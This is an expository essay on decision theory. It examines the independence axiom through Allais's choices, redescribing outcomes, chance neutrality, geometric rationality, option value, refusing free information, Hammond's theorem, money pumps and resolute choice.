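The philosopher John Broome tried to prevent this with a rule that two outcomes count as distinct exactly when some difference between them could justify a rational agent in preferring one of them. Gustafsson gives a similar rule in *Money-Pump Arguments*, on which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He accepts that some such limit is necessary, because otherwise someone could excuse any series of choices by describing the outcomes more finely.

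He illustrates the rule with someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if her only options are home and mountaineering, she goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. We could split "home" into "home when the alternative was Rome" and "home when the alternative was mountaineering", but this would protect her preferences from criticism only because nobody could offer her a choice between mountaineering and "home when the alternative was Rome". Gustafsson argues that it is cowardice she may reasonably care about, so the outcome should be described as "home, without being a coward". That outcome can occur in other choices, so the axioms can apply to it again.

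The parent should likewise say that she wants the decision to be fair. Independence then restricts her other preferences. If there is a 30% chance that a thief will take the car tonight whatever she decides, she must still prefer to toss for it, because the theft is common to both options. She must also value a fair decision equally in other choices where it has the same consequences, and can't invoke fairness only to excuse a violation of independence.

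These rules meet the objection that anything goes, but to apply Broome's rule to Allais's choices, we first have to decide whether it is rational to care about disappointment. Allais's preferences violate the axiom only if it isn't, because only then do winning nothing with disappointment and winning nothing without it count as the same outcome. The axiom can't settle whether it is rational, so we can use it to criticise his preferences only when we combine it with a view about what people may reasonably care about.

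An agent may also not care about everything she could care about. Baccelli and Mongin cite James Dreier's objection that preferences may be rational for someone with an unusual extra preference but not for the actual agent, who may lack it. They think it is better to separate two outcomes only if the agent actually prefers one of them. We could ask her whether she does, but they doubt that this would work for Allais's choices. A person may know that she would have regretted Gamble 2 without having a view on whether the gambles involved two kinds of zero.

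Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescribing the outcomes saves the axiom only by making it no longer apply. If "nothing" is two outcomes, the sure-thing principle permits Gambles 1 and 4, but it also permits Gambles 2 and 3, which hardly anyone would defend in the same way. They want the axiom to imply the puzzling choices once we describe them properly. In their view, the most important weakness of redescriptions is their lack of connection with the established methods and results of decision theory, so they turned to existing theories of regret and disappointment. They found that a theory could preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's preferences, but not both.

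Schwarz suggests keeping the expected-utility rule and restricting the utility function instead. Even a weak restriction gives the theory back some content. If disappointment is never pleasant, d can't be negative. Anyone who prefers Gamble 2 despite the possible disappointment must then prefer Gamble 4, where there is none, so the theory rules out choosing both Gamble 2 and Gamble 3. Schwarz accepts that it may sometimes be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and revise the rule. He regrets that both projects are called expected utility theory, and the shared name probably explains some of the dispute over whether the theory is empty.

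### A gamble whose result nobody tells you

In the 2026 discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, a reader called herbert w proposed a way to remove disappointment from Allais's choices. The amounts and probabilities stay the same, but the prizes go to a charity the chooser values, and she knows she will never find out what it received. If people still choose Gambles 1 and 4, he thinks we could conclude that they violate independence. He left open whether that would count against the axiom or against people's instincts.

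Another reader liked the idea but knew of no study like it. A third said that he would still choose Gambles 1 and 4 for a charity short of funds, because getting nothing would be so bad for it. For a well-funded charity, or for a friend who stood to win $10 or $50, he would choose Gambles 2 and 4. His explanation can't be right as it stands, because u(0) already represents how bad it is for the charity to get nothing, and Allais's choices contradict expected utility theory whatever the value of u(0). So he seems to violate independence without fearing disappointment, although one answer to a hypothetical question is very little evidence.

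Experiments with large hypothetical prizes come close to the test in that there is no draw, so no participant is actually disappointed. But participants have to imagine a real draw, and they can imagine the disappointment too.

Even a proper experiment would exclude only some redescriptions. A chooser who never learns the result may still hate the thought that she gambled with the charity's million, and "the charity got nothing because I gambled" is a different outcome from "the charity got nothing, as it probably would have anyway". An experimenter could weaken this motive by telling participants that they were advising a stranger who might ignore them. Each such change would leave a defender of the axiom with one fewer feeling to include in the outcome. If participants still showed Allais's pattern after all these changes, it would be hard to believe that feelings explain it.

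### Wanting the chance itself

Stefánsson and Bradley examine the assumption behind much of this dispute, which they call Chance Neutrality. The assumption is that once we take it as given that something is true, or that it is false, we should not care how likely it was. The blog post *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives an example in which the assumption looks obviously correct. If I know that a lottery ticket I found is the winning one, it would be irrational for me to wish that it came from a smaller lottery, where it would have had a better chance.

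Stefánsson and Bradley prove that Chance Neutrality leads to linearity in probability, given the Principal Principle, which tells us to match our degrees of belief to the known chances. We can see why by writing out what a chance p of getting some good G is worth:

V(chance p of G) = p × V(G, after a chance of p) + (1 − p) × V(no G, after a chance of p)

The Principal Principle supplies the weights p and 1 − p. Under Chance Neutrality, we can delete "after a chance of p" from both terms. The remaining values are the same for every p, so the value of the chance increases linearly with p. If we can't delete those words, the relationship may not be linear.

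Stefánsson and Bradley hold that rationality requires the Principal Principle but not linearity, so they conclude that it doesn't require Chance Neutrality either. A reader who finds Chance Neutrality more obvious can reverse the argument and conclude that rationality requires linearity. The parent's case seems to favour Stefánsson and Bradley, because she can know that the younger child has the car and still be glad that the older one had an equal chance. The ticket differs because nobody has a claim to it, and all I want from it is the money.

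In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) develop this idea further in a theory that allows what could have been to affect the value of what happens. They start from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. They extend it to propositions about what would have happened otherwise. Both Allais's preferences and the parent's then maximise desirability, though they can't maximise expected utility in the usual sense.

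Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, argues that chances, like money, may have diminishing marginal utility. Suppose that raising a child's chance of getting the car from zero to one half is worth 7, and raising it from one half to certainty is worth only 3. If the parent gives the car to one child, the total value is 10. If she tosses a coin, each child gets a one-half chance worth 7, and the total is 14. This explains, without a separate appeal to fairness, why she prefers to toss the coin.

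The same parent satisfies independence if we include the chances in the outcomes, and violates it if we leave them out. Faria prefers to leave out what she calls global properties of an action, such as hope and certainty, which the action has only because of all its possible results taken together. A million is certain because every ticket pays it, so she thinks it is misleading to record "certainty" as part of what happens on ticket 1. She would rather keep outcomes simple and make the model richer. She admits that no argument can fully show that including these properties in outcomes is mistaken, and that the choice depends on which model is better overall for the decision at hand.

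### Geometric rationality

*On The Independence Axiom* draws on the decision theory work of Scott Garrabrant, who openly rejects independence. He has proposed a rule, which he calls geometric rationality, that ranks the coin toss higher without redescribing the outcomes. It uses several utility functions instead of one. These can belong to different people or represent different concerns of the same person. To evaluate a lottery, we calculate its expected utility under each function and take the geometric mean of the results. For two functions with equal weight, this is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities.

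Suppose each child's utility is 9 with the car and 1 without it. Giving the car to either child has a value of √(9 × 1) = 3. Tossing a coin gives each child an expected utility of 5, so the toss has a value of √(5 × 5) = 5, and the parent strictly prefers it to either outcome. This preference depends on taking expectations before the geometric mean. If she took the geometric mean after the coin landed, she would get 3 either way, and the toss would also have a value of 3. With only one utility function, the rule reduces to expected utility.

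Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, in which case they will go there. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these would produce the choices he describes:

| City | Alice | Bob | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 3.46 |
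| Boston | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| California | 4 | 10 | 6.32 |

If California were out of the question, they would choose Boston. But when they plan for both possibilities, "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" gives Alice 4.4 and Bob 8.4, for a geometric mean of 6.08, while "California if possible, otherwise Boston" gives them 4 and 8.8, for a mean of 5.93. So they plan to go to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses their preference between Atlanta and Boston, which is a real violation of the independence axiom.

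The couple think it is Alice's turn in the remaining 20% of cases because California already serves Bob's hopes so well. A defender of independence will point out that Bob never gets to California in those cases. He has only had a chance of going, which the couple count as a benefit to weigh against his disappointment with Atlanta. So anyone who accepts the couple's reasoning must reject Chance Neutrality, at least for questions of fairness.

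The rule is also less flexible than redescription. It depends only on probabilities, so it gives the coin and the kindergarten teacher the same value, and a parent who prefers the coin still has to explain what else she cares about.

### Options wanted for their own sake

A person can value an option in the same two ways she can value a chance. The flat-hunter pays to hold the decent flat because she may end up living in it, and we could calculate the hold's option value without adding "having had a choice" to any outcome.

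Suppose she is already certain to get the better flat on Friday. The hold can't affect where she lives, so its option value is zero. If she would still pay for it because she likes having an alternative, we need to distinguish "the better flat, chosen from two" from "the better flat, with no alternative". Her plans with and without the hold are identical as lotteries over flats, so preferring one to the other is like preferring the coin to the teacher. Such a preference conflicts with the assumption that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, even before we apply independence.

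The economist Amartya Sen has argued that freedom of choice can be valuable in this way, and one of his examples is fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. Suppose someone will refuse food if she has the choice. If going hungry has the same utility whether or not she could have eaten, the formula for V(M) gives a menu of eating or going hungry the same value as a menu of only going hungry. If its utility is 7 when she could have eaten and 2 when she couldn't, the menu with food is better by 5. The utility of going hungry then depends on the menu, which Broome's rule permits because it is rational to prefer fasting to starving.

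Other cases of Sen's show that not every effect of a menu is of this kind. A guest accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. She changes her mind because the second offer is evidence about her host, not because she values a shorter menu for its own sake, and ordinary expected utility theory can allow for that. But someone who takes the middle-sized slice of cake when there are three, and the smaller when there are two, hasn't learned anything new about the cake. She wants to avoid taking the largest slice, so the outcome has to include whether her slice is the largest.

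Kreps's observer couldn't tell whether a diner who pays for a longer menu enjoys having the choice or is unsure of her future tastes. But the diner can work out the value she puts on the choice itself by asking what she would pay to have soup on the menu if she were certain she would never want it. She can add that amount to the menu's value, V(M), without double counting, because V(M) already includes everything the soup is worth to her as food.

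## What a kept option is worth to an agent that violates independence

Critics often object that the independence axiom leaves out second chances, and an agent who rejects the axiom does sometimes value options more than an expected-utility maximiser does. Suppose the flat-hunter can no longer rent the decent flat today but can still have it held until Friday, and suppose she follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². Waiting without the hold is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her. With the hold, the worst she can end up with is the decent flat, so waiting is worth 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. The hold is therefore worth 4.5 to her, but only 3 to an expected-utility maximiser. It is worth more to her because the squaring function gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and the hold improves the worst outcome.

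But the same rule can lead her to pay to get rid of an option, even one that costs nothing to keep and has no side effects. Whether she does depends on how she chooses once she has learned part of what will happen.

### Three ways to choose in a tree

Most arguments about choice over time assume a principle that *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Decision-Tree Separability and some economists call consequentialism. It holds that how rational an option is at a choice point doesn't depend on any part of the tree the agent can no longer reach. If the flat-hunter hears on Friday that she has lost the better flat, separability requires her to compare the decent flat with the sofa as if she had never applied for anything else.

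For an agent who violates independence, the plan that looks best at the start can include a choice she would no longer make when she reaches it, if she then judges that choice on its own merits, as separability requires. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with this.

- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will carry it out, and does the same again at each later choice point.
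- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later point, working backwards from the end of the tree, and picks the best plan among those she would actually carry out.
- A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if she would choose differently when considering only what is still possible.

Naive and sophisticated choosers both respect separability. Resolute choosers give it up.

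### An option with negative value

We can turn Allais's first choice into a decision tree. With probability 0.89, the agent receives $1 million and has nothing to decide. With probability 0.11, she reaches a choice point where she can take either $1 million or a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. As before, the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p².

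At the choice point, the million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth

(10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65

so she prefers the gamble. At the start, though, her two plans amount to Gambles 1 and 2, which are worth 1 and 0.9901 to her, so she prefers the plan to take the million.

Without the gamble, she would get $1 million whatever happens, and the tree would be worth 1. The option value of the gamble is the difference between the tree's value with it and its value without it.

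| Agent | Choice if she reaches the choice point | Value of the tree at the start | Option value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The gamble, against her plan | 0.9901 | −0.0099 |
| Sophisticated | The gamble, as she predicted | 0.9901 | −0.0099 |
| Resolute | The million, as she planned | 1 | 0 |
| Expected-utility maximiser | The gamble, as she planned | 1.09 | +0.09 |

The naive chooser expects to ignore the gamble, so she thinks the tree is worth 1 and wouldn't pay to remove the option. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't ignore it, so she would pay any fee that lowers her utility by less than 0.0099. If her utility rises evenly up to the first million, she would pay up to $9,900. The resolute chooser keeps the option and loses nothing, because she never uses it.

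This is a loss by the standards she has at the start. If she reaches the choice point, she will be glad to have the gamble, since she then values it at 1.65 and the million at 1. Her tastes and risk function haven't changed. She has only learned that she is in the 11% branch, and by separability she now ignores the 89% chance of a million that made gambling seem reckless.

An expected-utility maximiser cannot be in this position. For her, the tree is worth 0.89 times the utility of the common prize plus 0.11 times the utility of whatever she picks at the choice point, so the best pick at that point also makes the best plan. Having the gamble as an option adds 0.11 × (20/11 − 1) = 0.09 to her expected utility, whatever the common prize is.

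For Buchak's agent, the value of the same option at the same choice point depends on the common prize. If she gets nothing in the 89% branch, a plan to gamble is worth 0.02 and a plan to take the million is worth 0.0121. The gamble therefore has an option value of +0.0079, and she will carry out her plan. In the other tree, the same option is worth paying to remove.

Changing her tastes would only move the problem to a different tree. Someone who has Allais's preferences but, like Savage, prefers the guaranteed prize at the choice point will carry out her plan when the common prize is $1 million. When the common prize is nothing, she plans to gamble but takes the million at the choice point if she can, so the million is the harmful option in that tree.

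### Refusing free information

Keeping the gamble available means choosing between Gambles 1 and 2 only after learning whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. So the sophisticated chooser would also rather not learn this before choosing, even for free. Wakker proved that every violation of independence leads to a case of this kind.

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, but prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". Before she chooses between these mixtures, someone offers to tell her whether C has come up. If it has, she gets C whatever she chooses, and if it hasn't, she will choose B. Accepting therefore gives her the mixture with B, which she likes less. If she declines, she can choose the mixture with A, so she strictly prefers not to know.

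The news must not change her tastes, or alter her beliefs by more than its content warrants. A referee objected that the argument also assumed dynamic consistency, which means carrying out later the plan that was judged best at the start. If so, Wakker would have assumed what he wanted to prove, because dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence. He answered that his agent need only be a sophisticated chooser, who foresees her later choice and cannot commit herself to a different one. She does not have to approve of that choice in advance.

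Wakker admitted that the argument might still seem circular. Whenever someone has a good reason to refuse information, a defender of independence can say that the information had a side effect and so wasn't free. He suggested reading the paper partly as a proposal about how to model such cases. The side-effect reply has little force against the ticket example, because Buchak's agent cares only about money and its probabilities. She refuses the news without any fear, regret or extra effort that a fuller model could include.

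Sobel (1989), one of three commentators in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that Wakker's case requires a single draw to decide whether both mixtures yield C. If each mixture has its own draw and C is the best prize, the agent may want to hear the results before choosing, because she can then pick a mixture that yields C. If each mixture has an 89% chance of yielding C, hearing the results first would raise her chance of getting it to almost 99%. Wakker agreed that he had shown only that harmful information exists for every agent who violates independence, not that all information harms her.

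David Kelsey, another of the commentators, imagined a person who may carry a gene that will kill him at about 40. He refuses a test because he doesn't want to spend the next few years knowing that he will die, and the result wouldn't affect any of his decisions. Kelsey thought that Wakker had to call this irrational. Wakker replied that the man's utilities seem to depend on whether he knows. That reply is convincing, since years of dread are part of what the test would give him.

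Kelsey also noticed that the news in Wakker's example is worth nothing to an expected-utility maximiser, because she makes the same choice with or without it. He suggested that perhaps no decision rule gives information a positive value, but the bet on Eclipse is a counterexample. News about the jockey was worth 2 to an expected-utility maximiser because it could change her choice.

### Valuing the tree one piece at a time

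Irving LaValle, the third commentator, described a more practical difficulty. People usually simplify a large decision by working out what a later part is worth and treating that part as a single prize. He warned that an agent who violates independence can't safely do this.

The Allais tree shows why. At the choice point, the agent values the gamble at 1.65. If we replace the choice point with a sure prize worth 1.65, the tree seems to be worth

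1 + 0.11² × 0.65 ≈ 1.008

which is more than the sure million, so the option looks worth keeping. But when she considers the final probabilities, the same plan is worth only 0.9901. An expected-utility maximiser gets 1.09 by either method. LaValle concluded that someone who violates independence would have to plan with a complete view of everything in the future that matters to her.

She could instead accept the figure of 1.008 and give up the reduction axiom, so that the stages of a lottery matter to her in themselves. In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, Dillenberger (2010), prompted by evidence that people are more risk-averse when they see a risk resolve gradually, studies agents who evaluate lotteries in stages. An agent who did this with the squaring function would keep the option in the Allais tree, but she would still pay to avoid some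 news. If she held Gamble 2 and had nothing left to decide, it would be worth 0.9901 to her with a single draw, and only 0.9881 if she first learned whether the ticket was between 2 and 11.

### News that settles everything

The flat-hunter's hold is safe from these problems because Friday's news removes all the uncertainty before she chooses between the decent flat and the sofa. Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, proved that an agent who respects separability will never object to learning everything before she chooses, provided she satisfies a weak dominance condition. The condition is that replacing prizes in a lottery with others at least as good never makes the lottery worse. Buchak's rule satisfies it.

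In Allais's choice, complete news would tell the agent which ticket had won. She would take the million on ticket 1 and the $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and get a million on the rest. That is worth 1 + 0.10² = 1.01, so the news gains her 0.01. If she learns only whether the ticket is among the first eleven, she still risks getting nothing on ticket 1, and she loses 0.0099.

Schlee says his result partly answers the objection to theories without independence. It covers many ordinary backup plans, such as a spare key or a second job offer, where the person knows the outcome of each choice by the time she needs the fallback. It is less reassuring when the fallback is itself risky or she has to decide with only partial information.

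### When evidence may mislead

Buchak accepts that an agent who follows her rule will sometimes refuse free evidence, and argues that the refusal can be rational. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak, 2010) traces the refusal to the risk of misleading evidence. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains that, on her account, evidence misleads an agent in practice if it gives her good reason to do something that turns out worse than what she would have done without it. In Allais's choice, hearing that the ticket is among the first eleven leads her to gamble, which is better for her on tickets 2 to 11 but costs her a million on ticket 1. Expected utility theory implies that the possible benefit of looking always makes up for the risk of being misled, but it may not for someone who gives more weight to bad outcomes.

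Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, applies this to trust. On her account, having faith in a claim means acting on it without first looking for more evidence. One of her examples is telling a friend a secret, which is risky because it is a good idea only if the friend will keep it.

To put numbers on her example, we can suppose that telling the secret is worth 10 if the friend keeps it and 0 if not, and that saying nothing is worth 5. The agent is 90% sure that the friend will keep it. The agent could first ask an acquaintance, who has a 10% chance of giving a bad report. A bad report would lower the agent's confidence to 60%, and otherwise it would rise to about 93%.

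If she doesn't ask, telling the secret is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If she asks and gets a bad report, telling is worth only 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, so she will say nothing and get 5. Asking therefore gives her a 94% chance of at least 5 and an 84% chance of 10, which is worth

0.94² × 5 + 0.84² × 5 ≈ 7.95

so she does better not to ask. An expected-utility maximiser would tell the secret even after a bad report, since it would still be worth 6 to her. She has nothing to gain from asking, but nothing to lose either.

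The result changes if a bad report is always right. Suppose the acquaintance gives a bad report with a probability of 4%, and only when the friend would reveal the secret. Asking is then worth 0.94² × 5 + 0.9² × 5 ≈ 8.47, and Buchak's agent should ask. This fits Buchak's claim that whether faith is rational depends partly on how conclusive the evidence against it could be. Buchak argues that under expected utility theory, rational faith also requires high costs of looking or waiting. Under her more permissive theory, faith can be rational even if looking costs nothing.

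Her defence makes the refusal easier to understand. A person who trusts an old friend may reasonably fear being put off by unreliable gossip. But in ordinary life she usually fears that she will overreact, and any theory gives an agent who expects to overreact a reason to avoid the gossip. Buchak's agent expects to respond perfectly to the report, and avoids it because she disagrees in advance with the choice her own rule will recommend once she has heard it. *Can free evidence be bad?* reports a compelling intuition that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. Anyone who shares that intuition will count the agent's avoidance against the rule.

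### Does she at least have a duty to know?

Buchak's paper suggests a way to soften the conclusion. Avoiding evidence might be a good way for the agent to get what she wants but a bad way to form beliefs. Practical and epistemic rationality would then conflict, and we could explain our unease as a response to the epistemic failing.

Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this retreat fails if Buchak's kind of caution is rational. They assume that looking for evidence is epistemically rational when it promotes accurate beliefs, and that a cautious agent should judge her prospects of accuracy cautiously too. In their example, she is 65% confident in some claim, and the evidence will move her to 70% or 60% with equal probability. Moving to 70% will make her less accurate if the claim is false, and moving to 60% will do the same if it is true.

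We can compare her options using the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, which is minus the square of the gap between her confidence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. An ordinary risk-neutral agent expects −0.225 if she looks and −0.2275 if she doesn't, so she should look. But the Brier score doesn't suit an agent who squares probabilities, because she would rate some other level of confidence as more promising than her own. For her, Campbell-Moore and Salow divide the score by her confidence in whichever answer she thinks more likely. Applying her risk function to the result gives −0.470 if she looks and −0.455 if she doesn't. So even if she wants only to be accurate about this claim, she should not look at the evidence.

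They prove that such an example exists for every risk-avoidant agent with a smooth risk function, and that it holds for any measure of accuracy that meets a few conditions. One condition is that an agent must rate her own confidence as uniquely best. It is the most contentious because it forces people with different attitudes to risk to measure accuracy differently. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether we should reject Buchak's kind of caution or accept that avoiding evidence can be epistemically rational. Either way, a defender of Buchak's rule can't assume that the agent has an epistemic duty to look.

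### Paying for a worse result

*Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (Briggs 2015) raises a harder objection, that agents who follow Buchak's rule can adopt a strategy that leaves them worse off in every possible state than another available strategy would. For example, if the sophisticated chooser in the Allais tree pays a fee worth 0.005 to have the gamble removed, she ends up with 0.995 whichever ticket wins. If she had kept the option and taken the million at the choice point, she would have had 1 whichever ticket won.

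She can reply that this better strategy wasn't really open to her, because she knew she would gamble. A dieter who pays a restaurant to take the cake off the menu can say the same, and few people would call him irrational. But he can blame temptation for the choice he wants to prevent. Buchak's agent can't blame any such weakness, because she would gamble after applying her own rule correctly to accurate beliefs. Buchak has replied to Briggs that her claim about the rationality of such agents still stands, though she concedes that the objection highlights some drawbacks of her theory.

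Good's theorem and Wakker's result together show which agents face these costs. Suppose an agent respects separability, cares only about the final probabilities of outcomes, and can foresee her own choices. A free option can never make her prospects worse if she satisfies independence, but some free option will if she violates it. Many other options, like the hold on the flat, may still be worth more to her than to an expected-utility maximiser. Independence is therefore an odd axiom to give up for the sake of second chances. Schlee reports Mark Machina's answer that the agent should give up separability as well. She then does not need to refuse information or pay to lose an option, provided she can stick to her plan.

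## Whether sticking to a plan rescues an agent that violates independence

An agent who practices resolute choice would avoid these losses, but critics argue that she has no good reason to carry out her plan once she reaches a point where she would rather do something else.

Suppose the landlord is holding the decent flat for the flat-hunter, free of charge, until she hears about the better one on Friday. If she doesn't get the better one, she can either move into the decent flat or give it up and apply for a third flat, which is just as good as the better one and which she has a 75% chance of getting. If that application fails too, she will be on the sofa. The utilities are still 10, 6 and 0, her chance of getting the better flat on Friday is still one half, and she follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p².

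| Fallback | Value today, as part of the whole plan | Value on Friday, after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| The decent flat | 7 | 6 |
| A second application | 7.66 | 5.63 |

Today she would rather fall back on the second application, because that gives her an 87.5% chance overall of a flat worth 10. On Friday, if she considers only what is still possible, she would rather have the decent flat. Both plans include the same one-half chance of the better flat, so her preferences violate independence. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the second application both today (an expected utility of 8.75 against 8) and on Friday (7.5 against 6).

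### Hammond's theorem

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond shows that anyone who violates the axiom cannot avoid conflicts of this kind. He considers a rule that specifies which options are acceptable to an agent at each choice point in a decision tree. He makes three main assumptions.

- The rule covers every possible finite tree and always finds at least one option acceptable.
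- Her choice at any point is the same as it would be if the part of the tree still ahead of her were the whole problem. This is separability.
- If two trees allow her to reach the same lotteries, she ends up with the same ones in both, whatever the shape of the trees. Choosing in stages must therefore give her what she would get by choosing a complete plan at the start, so this assumption implies dynamic consistency.

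Hammond calls separability "consistency" and uses "consequentialism" for the assumption about the shape of the tree, while *On The Independence Axiom* uses "consequentialism" for separability.

We can derive independence by comparing three trees. In the first, the agent chooses between A and B. In the second, she gets that choice with probability p and otherwise gets C. In the third, she chooses immediately between "A with probability p, otherwise C" and "B with probability p, otherwise C". By separability, she makes the same choice in the second tree as in the first. The second and third trees offer the same two lotteries, so she must end up with the same one in both. She therefore chooses A over B exactly when she chooses the mixture with A over the mixture with B.

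The argument works for any A, B and C and any p above 0, because the rule covers every tree. If p = 0, she would never reach the choice between A and B, which is why Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, removes branches with zero probability. The same assumptions imply that she has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and adding continuity gives expected utility theory.

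Hammond thinks these assumptions are easier to accept than the usual axioms. He points out that theorists often treat a long decision as a single choice of plan, although in real decisions people can usually change their minds. An agent who rejects expected utility theory then risks revising her plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

But the theorem doesn't determine which assumption she should give up. A naive chooser plans the second application and then takes the decent flat. A sophisticated chooser predicts this, so she settles on a plan she will follow, even though she thinks another plan is better. If she could make one binding choice today, she would get a plan worth 7.66 to her, but choosing in stages gives her one worth 7. The shape of the tree therefore matters to both choosers. Only a resolute chooser gets 7.66 either way, by giving up separability.

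### Paying to cancel a free backup

*Money-Pump Arguments* argues that an agent who keeps separability must satisfy independence. Suppose the landlord offers to cancel the free hold today for a fee that would lower the flat-hunter's utility by 0.1 however things turn out. She knows all her options in advance and reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree.

1. If she keeps the hold and gets bad news on Friday, she will take the decent flat, because it will be worth 6 to her and the second application only 5.63.
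2. Keeping the hold therefore means falling back on the decent flat, a plan worth 7 today.
3. If she pays to cancel the hold, she will have to fall back on the second application. That plan is worth 7.66 − 0.1 = 7.56.
4. She pays the fee.

The table shows her utility under each plan. The columns cover everything that could happen, with probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8.

| Plan | First application succeeds | Only a second would succeed | Both would fail |
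|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel the hold | 9.9 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Keep the hold but apply again | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the hold and use it | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Whatever happens, paying leaves her 0.1 worse off than if she had kept the hold and ignored it. The sophisticated chooser who paid to remove a gamble from the Allais tree suffered the same kind of loss.

*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that she prefers one plan to another by some margin, so that a small enough fee won't change her mind. It also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force her to act irrationally in some possible situation. It therefore doesn't matter whether any landlord ever makes such an offer.

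The argument also relies on a modest form of backward induction. Critics of backward induction ask why an agent should expect to choose rationally at a point she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Here she pays at the first step and has no further trades, so Gustafsson needs to assume only that she stays rational, and expects to, at points she can reach without making a mistake.

She might object, as the chooser in the Allais tree could, that the better plan was never available to her. Gustafsson accepts that paying may be rational given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't rely on herself to carry out the better plan.

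*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley corrected this in a comment on the essay. On the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if she knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free, and a sophisticated chooser sometimes does. The original claim was based on a different picture, of a trader who accepts one bad swap after another. The essay now includes a note, added in response to Thornley, that only resolute choosers are immune.

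### The conflict without the fee

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion without a landlord or a fee. He assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan if she prefers another plan available to her at that point. He calls this the Principle of Prospect Guidance.

Today the flat-hunter prefers the plan of applying again, so the principle forbids her to follow the plan of taking the decent flat. On Friday, after bad news, she prefers the decent flat, so the principle forbids her to apply again. But if she gets bad news, she has to do one or the other, so her preferences force her to break the principle. The only other assumption Gustafsson needs is that rational preferences never force an agent to break it.

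This argument assumes less than the money pump, but the principle includes separability. It requires that, on Friday, the plans be judged only by what they can still lead to. A resolute chooser thinks this leaves something out, so she can reject the principle for the same reason she rejects separability.

### How much of the axiom these arguments support

Both arguments establish only a weak form of independence, under which an agent who prefers A to B doesn't prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with A. She can still be indifferent between the mixtures, which is enough to block the standard proof of expected utility theory.

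Gustafsson shows this with a deliberately strange theory in which outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling. The value of a lottery is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but if we mix each at even odds with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and the weak form of independence, but it is not a version of expected utility theory.

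To rule out such cases, we have to show that an agent who prefers A to B can't be indifferent between the two mixtures. Suppose she is indifferent. If we replace A with a slightly worse version that she still prefers to B, the mixture containing it becomes slightly worse, so she prefers the mixture with B. This violates the weak form, so the earlier arguments apply.

This step requires transitivity and the principle that replacing an outcome with a worse one makes a lottery worse. It also requires completeness, because otherwise she might have no ranking of the two mixtures. With the same assumptions, Gustafsson can extend the argument to the full axiom, including its requirements about indifference. In 2020 he doubted that a sequential dominance argument could support completeness. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness with a separate money pump, which requires further assumptions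 about how an agent should choose when she can't rank her options.

Allais's preferences need a separate argument, because someone who has them might be indifferent between $1 million and the lottery L, the ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. She would then violate the full axiom but not the weak form.

Gustafsson uses a generalised version of an argument by Howard Raiffa. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent Gamble 3 if it lands heads and Gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, she can pay $1 to exchange Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, or Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, and she will pay in either case. Before the toss, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If she always makes the exchange, her chances stay the same, but she is $1 poorer whatever happens. Gustafsson needs only a weak dominance principle to call this a loss. Buchak accepts a stronger one,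 so she would have to reject some other part of his argument.

### Why past risks might still matter

The best-known defence of resolute choice is Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute flat-hunter refuses the landlord's offer and applies again if Friday goes badly. She gets the plan she values at 7.66 without paying for it, so by the standards she has today she does better than a sophisticated chooser with the same preferences. McClennen notes that Hammond's assumption about the shape of the tree is partly a constraint on an agent's choice at the start. A resolute chooser can satisfy it, because she treats a choice in stages like a single choice of plan.

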